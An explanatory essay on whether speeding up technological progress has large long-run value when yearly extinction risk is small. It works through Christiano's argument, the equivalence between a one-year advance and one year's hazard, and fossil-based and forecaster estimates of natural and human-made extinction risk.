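# Does speeding up technological progress have large long-run value when yearly extinction risk is small?

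## What does it mean to speed up progress, and why might it not matter in the long run?

Technological progress over the past few centuries has made people richer, healthier and longer-lived, and most people conclude that faster progress would be better still. Whether it would also be better in the very long run is a separate question for ethics and the theory of economic growth. Over thousands or millions of years, reaching each invention slightly earlier may make little difference, while humanity's chance of survival may matter enormously. Faster progress could improve that chance if more advanced technology would protect humanity from some danger, because reaching that technology sooner would mean fewer years of exposure. But the danger may be very unlikely in any single year, and people disagree about whether that makes the benefit negligible.

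### Terms, and a small example

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of the future's value, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The hazard rate, δ, is the probability of an existential catastrophe per year, given that humanity has survived so far; δ₀ is this year's. Adding up the hazard rate over all future years gives the cumulative risk, X. Despite its name X is a running total and not a probability, so it can exceed 1. The survival probability, S, is the chance that no existential catastrophe ever occurs, and it follows from X:

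S = e^(−X)

(This is exact if risk accrues continuously, and very nearly exact for yearly steps so long as each year's hazard is small.)

The value of the future, W, is the expected total value of all years from now on. It is calculated by multiplying the value of each year by the chance that humanity still exists then, and adding up the results. Future value is not discounted, so a good year 50,000 years from now counts as much as an equally good year today. The value of the present year, u₀, is a convenient unit.

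Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard rate is 0.1% a year for the next 200 years and then zero for a million years, after which we stop counting. Suppose also that every year is as good as the present one. Then X is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, and S is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. The 200 dangerous years contribute about 181 u₀ to the total, a bit less than 200 because humanity may not survive them all. The million safe years contribute about 819,000 u₀. W is therefore roughly 819,000 u₀, and almost all of it comes from the safe years. Raising S by one percentage point would add 10,000 u₀, more than fifty times the value of the whole dangerous period.

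When the future is this long and everyone in it counts equally, an action that affects only the next few decades changes W by a tiny fraction, whereas one that changes S has a large effect on W.

### A head start and a faster pace

"Speeding up progress" can mean two different things. We can draw history as a curve, with time on the horizontal axis and a single measure of how advanced civilisation is on the vertical axis, combining its technology, science, wealth and institutions.

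Advancing progress by a year shifts the rest of that curve one year to the left. Progress speeds up temporarily and then returns to its usual pace, and from then on civilisation is always where it would otherwise have been a year later. Ten years at 110% of the normal speed would produce this one-year advance. A permanent acceleration instead makes the curve steeper, so the lead keeps growing.

A temporary rise in growth has a much smaller long-run effect than a permanent one. In a country where income per head normally grows by 2% a year, a single year of 2.1% growth makes the country about 0.1% richer at every later date than it would have been, which puts it about 18 days ahead. If growth stays at 2.1%, the lead is about five years after a century and about fifty after a millennium. Few policies could plausibly raise growth permanently. More often they raise the level of income, or lift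 the growth rate for a while before the effect fades. The one-year advance is therefore more realistic, and also easier to reason about.

### The ordinary case for progress

Cato Unbound's *Economic Growth?* (2019) lists the main claims in the usual case for speeding up progress: health, living standards, education and leisure all track a society's wealth, and even small changes in the growth rate have enormous effects over time. It adds that sustained growth is the best investment anyone can make in the well-being of future generations. This case doesn't depend on humanity having a future millions of years long.

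Even the 18-day head start is worth a lot. The economist Matt Clancy uses this case, one year of American growth at 2.1% instead of 2%, in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* on the Abundance and Growth Blog. The gain is tiny in any one year, but it recurs every year afterwards across the whole population, and a 2026 post on Marginal Revolution puts the cumulative value at roughly a trillion dollars. That fits a rough calculation, since 0.1% of an economy of some $30 trillion is $30 billion a year, which adds up to a trillion in three or four decades. A full year's advance is about twenty times as long, so on the same reckoning it would be worth something like $20 trillion to the United States alone.

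These benefits are large, and they remain even if the following argument is right. The problem is with the claim about future generations, which depends heavily on how many generations one has in mind.

### Christiano's objection: progress has to level off

The best-known challenge comes from the computer scientist Paul Christiano (2014), in *On progress and prosperity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good. Christiano thinks that society underestimates the gains from economic and technological progress, and that these gains are the main consideration for anyone who cares only about the next hundred years, or perhaps even the next five hundred. He describes his disagreement with advocates of progress as painful, since slower growth harms people alive today and their children and grandchildren. But he gives a future person's welfare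 nearly as much weight as a living person's, and most future people may live far beyond the next five hundred years.

Christiano rejects the argument that because progress has gone together with better lives and a better ability to cope with problems, it will presumably continue to do so, and contributions to it are therefore very valuable. He answers that once a past pattern has a clear explanation, the pattern itself is no further evidence, and predictions should be based on the explanation. Here the explanation is simple. Better technology at a given time makes life better at that time and leads to better technology a little later. Nothing else in the historical record needs explaining. The question is then whether this mechanism makes life any better for people in the very distant future.

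Christiano thinks speeding up progress doesn't matter in the long run, because growth has to end long before humanity does. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that if growth continued at 1% of its current rate for 1% of the Sun's remaining lifetime, every atom in the galaxy would have to be about 10¹⁴⁰ times as valuable as the whole of modern society. (With growth of 3% a year today and five billion years left for the Sun, the figure is actually more than 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ per atom, but the conclusion is the same.) Once growth levels off, people live in what Christiano calls a "saturated" world, where further progress makes very little difference, so their lives are the same whether that world arrived early or late.

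He imagines magically replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The years from 1800 to 1900 become much more pleasant, but in the long run "all of the same things happen (just 100 years sooner)". Christiano had made the point in *How useful is “Progress”?* (2013) that going faster changes when humanity reaches its destination but doesn't change the destination.

The argument does not depend on any particular technology, and Christiano remarks that he could have made it just as well in 1500. The five centuries of improvement since then are not evidence against it, because someone who expects progress to level off and someone who expects it to continue would predict the same things until it levels off. This seems right, because the case for leveling off rests on physical limits, and past living standards cannot confirm or refute it.

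An obvious objection is that reaching the saturated world earlier leaves more time in it. One commenter on the essay argued that if we skipped straight from 2015 to 2016, history would contain one year less of early twenty-first-century life and one year more of the saturated world, which may be incredibly valuable. Whether that extra year exists depends on what ends history. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that if history ends at a given stage of progress, the advance only brings the end a year closer. Another version of the objection is that a civilisation that starts spreading through space a year earlier can reach slightly more resources. The reply on the thread was that the extra fraction is very small, so most of anyone's long-run influence comes from changing the probability of having a long future at all.

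### Threats that arrive by the calendar

The saturation argument is most vulnerable on that probability. If humanity faces a major challenge on the way to the saturated world, and can overcome it only if it is advanced enough by then, an earlier start could determine whether it succeeds and so shape its entire long-run future.

Christiano had anticipated this, arguing that almost every problem that could permanently change human affairs is created by humans through technology. Faster progress improves people's ability to cope with these problems, but it also brings them on sooner, at almost the same rate. He found it implausible that the level of sophistication reached by a particular year, such as 2100, would determine the whole future. He allowed that faster progress might make society function better, and so handle each problem better when it comes, but he thought this speculative. He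 also noted that being wealthy at a given stage of development is different from having reached it quickly.

A commenter replied that the calendar-year scenario was basically true rather than implausible. The timing of asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions does not depend on humanity's level of technology, nor would the timing of an alien arrival if intelligent aliens found us first. Such events are very rare, but over a long enough period one is nearly certain, so there will eventually be a year in which humanity's survival depends on how advanced it is. The commenter leaned strongly towards thinking that the main threats to humanity are external ones like these, and saw broad progress as a sensible defence against unknown external threats.

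In his answer, Christiano put the combined risk from aliens and natural disasters at less than 0.01% a year, a figure central to this debate. He offered it as a rough personal estimate, without a calculation, and thought aliens contributed far less to it than natural disasters. He reasoned that the relevant timescales for aliens run to hundreds of millions of years and probably billions, so a first visit would have to be timed very precisely to fall in any particular period of 10,000 years. If the visit were equally likely to happen at any time in a billion years, the chance of it falling in one such period would be 1 in 100,000.

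### Is 0.01% a year small?

Christiano thought that a yearly risk of 0.01% made the effect of faster progress "quite small". The commenter estimated an even lower risk, but denied that 0.01% was small in this context. If progress continues for another thousand years, a yearly risk of 0.01% gives a chance of about 9.5% that a make-or-break event happens while humanity is still advancing.

Christiano replied that the thousand years don't affect the result, because in the commenter's own model an extra year of progress is worth as much as avoiding one year's extinction risk, however long progress lasts. The commenter basically agreed, and explained that the longer period was meant to show why 0.01% should be taken seriously.

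Another participant argued that the period in which a head start matters is even shorter. If the chance of coping with a disaster rises with the logarithm of humanity's resources, a year's head start helps most while growth is exponential. At 2% growth a year, each year adds about 0.02 to the logarithm, however rich humanity already is. If growth later comes only from spreading through space, so that resources increase with, say, the cube of time, one more year after the first thousand adds only about 0.003. The risk from asteroids that arrive in that later era is therefore a much weaker reason to speed up progress now.

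By this point the two sides were mostly comparing 0.01% with different things. Although it is a small share of the future, 0.01% of the 819,000 u₀ in the example above is about 82 u₀, so a single year's head start would be worth about 82 years as good as the present one. Christiano compared it with what else the same effort could achieve, and thought that work on better institutions and decision-making would quite easily do more good. The commenter was pessimistic about that, because they saw clear examples of people speeding progress up and none of people reliably steering it. They thought external threats could deserve the effort even if they were no bigger than human-made ones, as long as they were more than trivial and easier to do something about.

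The value of faster progress also depends on whose benefit we count. One reader of the essay objected that skipping from 1800 to 1900 would be an immense gain whatever happened in the long run, which is plainly true for the people of the nineteenth century. Faster progress can be worth a great deal to people alive now and their grandchildren, even if the extinction risk is zero. The harder question concerns everyone who will ever live, counted equally. Does advancing all progress by one year raise W by many times u₀, and by more than the same effort would if it went directly into lowering the hazard rate?

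## Why would a year of progress be worth one year's extinction risk?

Christiano and the commenter agreed that, in the commenter's model, a year of progress is worth one year's extinction risk. The arithmetic takes only a few lines, but a small mistake in it gives an answer about a thousand times too high.

### One dangerous year fewer

Suppose humanity faces a single natural danger, such as asteroid impacts, with a hazard rate of δ every year. After T more years of progress at the normal pace, engineers finish a technology that ends the danger for good, such as a reliable way of deflecting any asteroid. Humanity then faces δ for T years and nothing afterwards, so the cumulative risk is

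X = δ × T

Now suppose a burst of faster progress puts civilisation one year ahead. Asteroids are as frequent as before, but the engineers finish after T − 1 years, and the cumulative risk becomes

X = δ × (T − 1) = δT − δ

The burst has lowered X by δ, one year's extinction risk. Since S = e^(−X), this multiplies the survival probability S by e^δ, which is almost exactly 1 + δ when δ is small. With a hazard rate of 0.01%, S rises by 0.01% of its previous value.

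To get from survival to value, suppose the safe era is very long. Nearly all of W then lies in it, and humanity enjoys that value only if it gets through the dangerous years. Raising S by a small fraction therefore raises W by almost the same fraction, and a year of progress adds about

δ × W

Eliminating extinction risk for one year, without changing the pace of progress, would also reduce X by δ and add about δ × W. In this sense, a year of progress is worth as much as eliminating one year's extinction risk.

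With the numbers from the thread, δ is 0.01% and T is 1,000 years. X starts at 0.1 and S at about 90.484%. A one-year advance lowers X to 0.0999 and raises S to about 90.493%, a gain of about 0.009 percentage points. If a million safe years follow, each as good as the present one, W is about 906,000 u₀ and the gain is about 91 u₀. (Strictly, we should subtract the ordinary life that the skipped year would have contained, which here costs about 1 u₀.)

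### Pausing the asteroids

Christiano described the same result another way, as speeding up progress by a year being equivalent to a one-year pause in the processes that generate doom.

If every asteroid stopped in its orbit for twelve months while research and industry on Earth carried on as usual, humanity would gain a year's technology without running any risk. It would then have 999 dangerous years ahead instead of 1,000, just as it would after a sudden one-year leap in technology. The safe era would begin a year later than it would after the leap, but the chance of reaching it would be the same.

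The same reasoning applies to smaller efforts. Making all progress 1% faster for one year puts civilisation about three and a half days ahead and reduces X by 1% of δ. Cutting the chance of a fatal asteroid impact by 1% for one year reduces X by the same amount. We can therefore compare the two efforts directly, although we would still need to find out which is cheaper.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks that advancing everything by a year might take work comparable to what everyone alive does in a year. He expects even a very good opportunity to bring an advance of days rather than years. In the example, a one-day advance lowers the cumulative risk by about 1 in 3.65 million. Because W is so large, that is still worth about a quarter of u₀, or three months of present-day life for the whole of humanity.

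### Why the thousand years drop out

A one-year head start ends the danger one year sooner, so it only helps if the asteroid would otherwise have struck during that year. It therefore removes little of the 9.5% chance of catastrophe over the thousand years.

In the example, the engineers finish after 999 years instead of 1,000, so the head start protects humanity only from an asteroid in the thousandth year. This matters only if humanity survives the first 999 years (a probability of about 90.493%) and an asteroid would then strike in the following year (0.01%). Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.009%, the same gain as before. To gain the full 9.5 percentage points, civilisation would have to advance by all thousand years at once.

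The value of the head start depends very little on how long the dangerous period lasts. The figures below are for a hazard rate of 0.01%.

| Dangerous years left (T) | Survival at the normal pace | Survival after a one-year advance | Gain in percentage points | Gain as a share of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.005% | 99.015% | 0.0099 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 90.484% | 90.493% | 0.0090 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 36.788% | 36.792% | 0.0037 | 0.01% |

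In the thread, Christiano said that a year's head start lowers the total probability of doom by the yearly probability. That estimate is very close when the total danger is small, but too high when the danger lasts ten thousand years, because humanity will then probably go extinct before the head start can help. As a share of S, and therefore of W, the gain is 0.01% in every row, whatever the value of T.

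The length of the dangerous period still affects W, the value we should expect from the future. Someone who thinks the danger will last ten thousand years should use a lower W, and so get a lower δ × W, than someone who thinks it will last a hundred. But they should agree that a year of progress is worth a fraction δ of W.

The length of the safe era matters a great deal. Ord considers an advance that brings forward each stage of human well-being without changing extinction risk. He finds that its value depends on how good life is now and how good it will be at the end, so it is worth no more over a billion years than over a million unless the extra time lets humanity reach greater heights. Lowering extinction risk, by contrast, is worth a fixed fraction of everything that follows, so its value grows with the length of the future. Ord notes that if an advance also lets humanity avoid the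 risk from the period it skips, this could make the advance worthwhile even in cases where it would otherwise do harm.

### Dangers that fade, and several at once

Real dangers are unlikely to disappear suddenly. Astronomers might find more of the threatening asteroids each decade while engineers get better at deflecting them. Suppose the yearly hazard rate starts at 0.01% and falls in a straight line to zero over 1,000 years. The cumulative risk is then 0.05, half what it would be if the rate stayed at 0.01% throughout, and the survival probability is about 95.1%.

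After a one-year advance, humanity is as well protected each year as it would otherwise have been a year later. This lowers each year's extinction risk by only 0.00001 percentage points, but over a thousand years the reductions add up to 0.01 percentage points, which again equals this year's risk.

The yearly hazard rates form a list: δ₀ this year, δ₁ next year, δ₂ the year after, and so on. If these hazards depend on how advanced civilisation is, moving civilisation one year ahead changes the list to δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and so on. The new list is the old one without δ₀, so X falls by δ₀ whatever the later numbers are, as long as they add up to a finite total.

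The same reasoning applies to several dangers at once, because their hazard rates add. Suppose asteroids pose a 0.003% extinction risk each year and will stop being a threat after 300 years, while supervolcanoes pose a 0.007% risk each year and will remain a threat for 2,000. Advancing progress by one year ends each threat a year sooner, which removes 0.01% of risk in total, regardless of how long each threat would have lasted.

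We should count only the dangers that progress will eventually remove. If 0.006 of the 0.01 percentage points came from something no technology could ever prevent, a year's advance would avoid only the remaining 0.004 points, because the unpreventable risk would continue at the same rate however advanced humanity became. In the Forethought paper, Ord suggests that models of progress should allow for such mixed cases, in which the hazard depends partly on the date and partly on what humanity has achieved.

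### Dangers that get worse before they get better

The result is least intuitive when the hazard rate rises before it falls. Many people think human-made dangers follow this pattern, since technology may make it easier to engineer a deadly pathogen well before it makes everyone safe from one. Faster progress then brings the most dangerous period closer, which seems like a reason to slow down.

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, analyse this case. In their simplest model the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. They add up the risk by level of technology instead of by year:

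X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Here δ(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A, and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances at that level. The faster technology advances, the less time humanity spends at each level, so 1/Ȧ measures that time. The risk at each level is the hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there, and X is the sum of these risks over all levels.

Unless there is a recession or permanent stagnation, humanity passes through each level of technology exactly once. A burst of faster progress doesn't change δ(A), the yearly risk at each level, but it shortens the time spent at the levels where it happens. For example, progressing at 110% of the normal speed for ten years avoids a tenth of the current yearly risk in each of those years. If the risk stays roughly constant, that adds up to one year's risk, δ. The burst doesn't shorten the time spent at any later level, including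 the most dangerous one.

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.01% now, rises steadily to 0.1% over the next century, and falls steadily to zero over the century after that. A one-year advance today has two effects:

- In each year of the first century the hazard rate is 0.0009 percentage points higher than it would have been, because civilisation is a year further up the slope. This adds 0.09% to the cumulative risk.
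- In each year of the second century it is 0.001 percentage points lower, because civilisation is a year further down the other side. This subtracts 0.1%.

The net effect is to cut extinction risk by 0.01%, which is today's yearly hazard rate. The peak in the hazard rate comes a year earlier, but it is just as high and lasts just as long. The same burst of progress a century from now, at the peak, would cut the risk by about 0.1%.

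The burst makes extinction more likely over the first century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that such an advance can look harmful to people living through it even though it improves humanity's chance of lasting survival. All of the benefit comes after the peak, when the people who took the extra risk may be long dead.

The two economists also work through a larger leap, using a simulated economy in which the hazard rate is 0.1% today, grows by 2% a year, and starts to fall about 25 years from now. A sudden ten-year leap today removes the next ten years of hazard. That hazard totals about 1.1%, rather than 1%, because the rate is rising. The leap raises the probability of survival by roughly 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%. The economists chose these numbers partly to make the illustration clear, so the 65% is not a forecast.

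The formula works in reverse for setbacks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard may have been much lower then, so someone who cared only about the next few years might welcome the change. But humanity would have to repeat the past century's nuclear standoffs, polluting industrialisation and biotechnological dangers to get back to where it is now. The setback would add that century's risk to X without removing any.

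Their model covers only human-caused dangers. They leave out the possibility that better technology protects against asteroids and other natural threats, and say that including it would strengthen their main results.

### The lead has to last

In all these examples, civilisation stays a year ahead until the danger is over. A lead that fades earlier is worth much less and may even do harm.

In the thousand-year asteroid example, if progress speeds up this decade but the lead disappears after 500 years, the engineers still finish their deflection system on the original date, so the speedup does not reduce the risk from asteroids. If protection instead improves gradually, a lead that lasts 500 years brings half the benefit, 0.005%.

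A temporary lead is worse still when the hazard is rising. In the two-century example, suppose civilisation runs a year ahead for the first fifty years and then slips back to its original path. Each of those fifty years is slightly more dangerous, which adds 0.045% to the cumulative risk, and no lead remains in the second century to offset the increase. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore treat a temporary rise in the level of technology separately. Its effect depends on whether the higher level is more or less dangerous than the normal one, whereas a lasting advance always lowers X if X is finite.

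The Forethought paper argues that a lead should last if every part of civilisation moves ahead together. A lead in only some areas is less likely to last, because the areas left behind may hold back further progress in the rest.

### A permanently faster pace

With a permanent acceleration, the lead keeps growing while the danger lasts. Suppose progress is 1% faster from now on. Humanity then covers the thousand dangerous years of progress in about 990.1 years (1,000 ÷ 1.01), which saves 9.9 years of exposure. X falls from 0.1 to about 0.0990, and the chance of survival rises from about 90.48% to about 90.57%. That gain of about 0.09 percentage points is roughly ten times the gain from a single year's advance.

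T does matter here. With a hundred dangerous years left, the same 1% acceleration would save just under one year, slightly less than a one-off advance of a full year. With ten thousand left, the acceleration would save 99 years. It always removes about 1% of the remaining cumulative risk, so its value depends on that total and not only on this year's risk. The commenter's thousand years would belong in the calculation if the question were about permanently faster progress.

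A permanent acceleration also reduces the time spent at the most dangerous levels of technology. In the two-century example, where the hazard rises tenfold before it falls, making progress 1% faster throughout saves only about two years. But some of that time comes from the most dangerous decades, so the cumulative risk falls by about 0.10%, compared with 0.01% for a one-year burst today.

Ord argues that a permanent acceleration, if possible at all, was probably going to happen at some point anyway, so whoever starts it early only brings forward its date. This weakens the case that these figures might seem to make for aiming at permanent accelerations. Ord thinks the agricultural and industrial revolutions did speed up human history, so lasting accelerations seem possible. But farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers can't take credit for all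 the progress that farming made possible.

Suppose a reform in the organisation of science makes all progress 1% faster, and that without today's reformers someone else would have introduced it fifty years later. Civilisation gains a hundredth of a year on its original path each year for fifty years, so the reformers produce a lead of half a year, which then stops growing. With a constant hazard rate, the reform is worth half of δ × W. A calculation that assumed the lead would keep growing permanently would give a much larger value.

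Ord doesn't think this applies to everything. Some inventions, such as the phonetic alphabet, appeared only once, and their main effect may have been to speed up progress. So a few people may have permanently changed the pace of progress, though it would be hard to know in advance that you were doing so.

### The assumptions

Christiano called the result extremely robust, and with respect to the shape of the hazard curve it is. The danger can end suddenly or gradually, there can be one danger or twenty, and things can get worse before they improve. The result is much less robust to changes in how progress and danger are connected. It needs four assumptions:

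- Technology lowers the hazard. If an asteroid threat ended on a fixed date because the asteroids moved into safer orbits by themselves, arriving at that date with better technology would not remove a year of exposure. The same is true if the protection depends on the calendar, for instance because astronomers need decades of observations whatever telescopes they have.
- The hazard ends, or at least falls fast enough for X to be finite. If humanity faced the same risk every year forever, extinction would be certain sooner or later with or without the extra year of progress, and there would be no probability of lasting survival to raise.
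- All progress moves together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their result requires a perfectly balanced acceleration in everything that affects the hazard rate. If a dangerous technology arrived a year early and the protection against it arrived on the original date, humanity would face an extra year of danger instead of one fewer.
- Progress adds no new danger of its own. Later technologies may be dangerous, as in the two-century example, as long as humanity would have reached them anyway and the risk builds up with the time spent living with them. If the risk comes instead from the act of invention, such as an experiment that might go disastrously wrong the first time anyone tries it, humanity runs that risk once at any speed, and hurrying doesn't remove it.

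## How large is the yearly risk that progress could remove?

If those assumptions hold, a year of progress is worth a fraction δ of the future, where δ is the yearly risk that progress could remove. Christiano's 0.01% was a rough ceiling on the yearly risk from natural disasters and aliens together. Fossils give a much better estimate of natural risk, and that estimate is far lower than 0.01%. Human-made risk has no comparable record, and estimates of it rest mostly on judgement, but nearly all of them are much higher.

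### What humanity's survival so far implies

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimate natural extinction risk from how long humanity has already survived. This method accounts for unknown dangers as well as known ones, because our ancestors faced both. Listing the known hazards and adding up their estimated probabilities of causing extinction could miss a danger nobody has discovered.

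If the natural hazard rate is a constant, μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If μ were 0.01%, the chance of lasting that long would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. If μ were one in a million, it would be about 82%. Our survival is therefore very strong evidence against a rate of 0.01%, but hardly any against one in a million.

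The three researchers bound the yearly natural risk by finding the rate that would make this record ten times less likely than if natural risk were practically zero. For a record of 200,000 years, that rate is 1 in 87,000 a year, and they think the true rate is probably lower. They also find the rate that would make the record a million times less likely, and treat it as a nearly certain upper limit. Counting from an earlier date lowers both figures.

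| Start of the record | Length in years | Likely ceiling on yearly risk | Nearly certain ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

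Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the figure of 1 in 870,000. That is about 0.000115% a year, or about 87 times lower than 0.01%. Christiano wasn't wrong, because he said "less than" 0.01%. But the 0.01% figure that he and the commenter argued over is too high for natural extinction risk, even by the most cautious test in the table.

The best guess is also lower than the ceiling. Someone who first thought every yearly extinction rate equally likely, and then learned that the genus had lasted two million years, would expect a rate of about 1 in 2 million and give a 10% chance to anything above 1 in 870,000.

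Using the whole genus is questionable because most species of *Homo* died out, and the calculation ignores those extinctions as long as one lineage survived. But estimates based on individual species are similar. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record, which corresponds to a yearly risk of roughly one in a million. Our ancestors may have caused some of these extinctions.

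Extinction rates among other mammals provide a further check. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors consider is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. That is slightly above the ceiling for the genus but far below both ceilings for *Homo sapiens*, and several other estimates are below 1 in 2 million. Humans should be less likely to go extinct than a typical mammal, because they live almost everywhere, eat almost anything and number in the billions.

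### Only survivors can look back

A species that dies out early never calculates its extinction rate. If developing science always took about 200,000 years, every species able to do this calculation would have survived at least that long, however dangerous its world had been. It could therefore learn little about the danger from its long survival.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much this matters by treating the arrival of science as a chance event that could come early or late. Even if science is extremely unlikely in any given year, the likely ceiling on yearly risk rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. It rises so little because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that reach science do so unusually fast. If species typically died out after a thousand years, those few would have about a thousand years of history behind them, far less than our 200,000.

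This reply fails if science cannot develop early. If science always took 195,000 years to develop, only the last 5,000 years would be evidence of safety. The researchers find such a fixed schedule implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, while modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This shows that timing varied a great deal, but it doesn't show that science could have arrived within a few thousand years. The mammal data seem more convincing here, because the extinction of another species long ago has little effect on whether humans exist to observe it.

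A more serious limitation is that the bound covers only dangers that have not grown. Modern conditions could make a natural event worse. A government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack, or air travel might spread a disease that would once have died out locally. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, relay a similar warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum, that the bound does not account for the fragility of modern civilisation. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors accept the point, but show that for natural disease to pose a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 1,000, modern life must have multiplied the danger at least 14 times, or 870 times on the genus bound, so most of that risk would be human-made.

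The record also covers only extinction. Hunter-gatherers had no industrial civilisation to lose, so we can't infer from their survival how often an eruption might cause a permanent collapse of one. Such a collapse would also count as an existential catastrophe, and including it could push the natural δ above the bound.

### Asteroids, volcanoes, disease and aliens

Asteroids at least 1 km wide hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and those at least 5 km wide about once every six million. Most of the smaller ones probably wouldn't threaten our species. Impacts that throw up enough dust to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once every 15 million years. The asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs was about 10 km wide, and some researchers think a few human populations would survive even an impact of that size.

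Surveys have already lowered the estimated risk from asteroids by showing that the known ones are very unlikely to hit us soon. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, astronomers have worked out the paths of 95% of asteroids more than 1 km wide, and Ord puts the chance of such an impact in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. That is 1 in 12 million a year, about 24 times lower than the long-run frequency. Progress could remove most of the remaining risk by finding the other asteroids and learning to deflect them, but even if every impact of this size caused human extinction, that would lower the yearly extinction risk by at most 1 in 12 million.

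The frequency of large volcanic eruptions is much less certain. Estimates for eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres range from one every 17,000 years to one every 1.1 million. If the higher frequency is right, our species has lived through about a dozen of them, so they can't usually cause extinction. The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, which is evidence against some researchers' earlier view that it nearly wiped out humanity. Estimates for eruptions on Toba's scale range from one every 60,000 years to one every six million. Volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could cause human extinction.

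Flood basalts, vast outpourings of lava that continue for hundreds of thousands of years, are a better candidate. Geologists think they played a large part in three of the five great mass extinctions. They occur once every 20 to 30 million years, which caps the risk at about 1 in 20 million a year. Nobody can stop an eruption of either kind, so progress would have to help people survive the consequences, for example by growing food without much sunlight. That would also help after an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. With a flood basalt, people would at least have many centuries to adapt.

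Natural pandemics kill far more people than asteroids or volcanoes do, but to cause extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Even the epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas, which killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population, left survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh, who wrote the review's assessment, knows of no credible account of how a natural disease could cause extinction by itself, though he thinks one could contribute to it alongside other disasters.

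In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In a follow-up survey, the median superforecaster gave natural pathogens a 0.0018% chance of causing extinction by 2100, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 1 in 4.3 million a year. Ord's figure of 0.01% for a century comes to 1 in a million a year. Vaccines, disease surveillance and quarantine already offer protection that earlier humans lacked, and better versions could presumably remove much of the remaining risk. But modern travel also spreads infections much faster.

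Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts close enough to do serious harm occur less than once every 100 million years, which makes them rarer than flood basalts. Alien contact adds even less risk if Christiano's argument from timing is right, because one fatal visit at a random moment in a billion years is a risk of one in a billion a year. Christiano made an exception for aliens who check on Earth periodically and exterminate any advanced life they find. But faster progress might only bring such an attack forward, because its timing would depend on how advanced humanity was, and he thought it unclear what we could do about a hostile visit.

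Adding the caps for asteroids and flood basalts to the superforecasters' figure for pandemics gives about 1 in 2.7 million a year. In the main tournament, the superforecasters gave extinction from non-human causes a 0.0043% chance by 2100, or about 1 in 1.8 million a year. Both are close to the 1 in 2 million that the survival of the genus suggests. The forecasters may well have known about the fossil argument, so their estimates are not quite independent of it. Still, it is hard to find any method that puts natural extinction risk anywhere near 0.01% a year.

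### Estimates of human-made risk

The best-known estimate of total risk comes from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six. That is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.18% a year, some 1,600 times the natural bound. More than half of the total comes from AI that does not share human goals, a risk Ord puts at one in ten. He ranks engineered pandemics lower, at one in 30, and nuclear war lower still, at one in 1,000.

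Ord claims only that these numbers are of the right order of magnitude. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it reasonable to regard them as partly guesswork, and note that the philosopher David Thorstad considers the figures for climate change and engineered pandemics too high. But the argument for a high figure doesn't depend entirely on future inventions. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk in 1962 was at least 0.03%, about 290 times the natural bound. However, that year was exceptionally dangerous, and Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors chose the one-in-a-thousand assumption for illustration.

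The economist Nicholas Stern used a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% in his 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government. He gave future people slightly less weight only because they might never exist. At 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction within a century is about 9.5%. Stern chose the rate as a modelling assumption, so it is weak evidence about the size of the danger.

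Surveys at least combine many people's judgements. In a 2008 survey, researchers on global catastrophes estimated a 19% chance of extinction before 2100, or about 0.23% a year. In the much more thorough 2022 tournament, 169 people spent months writing forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives a median chance of extinction by 2100 of 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. These correspond to 0.08% and 0.013% a year.

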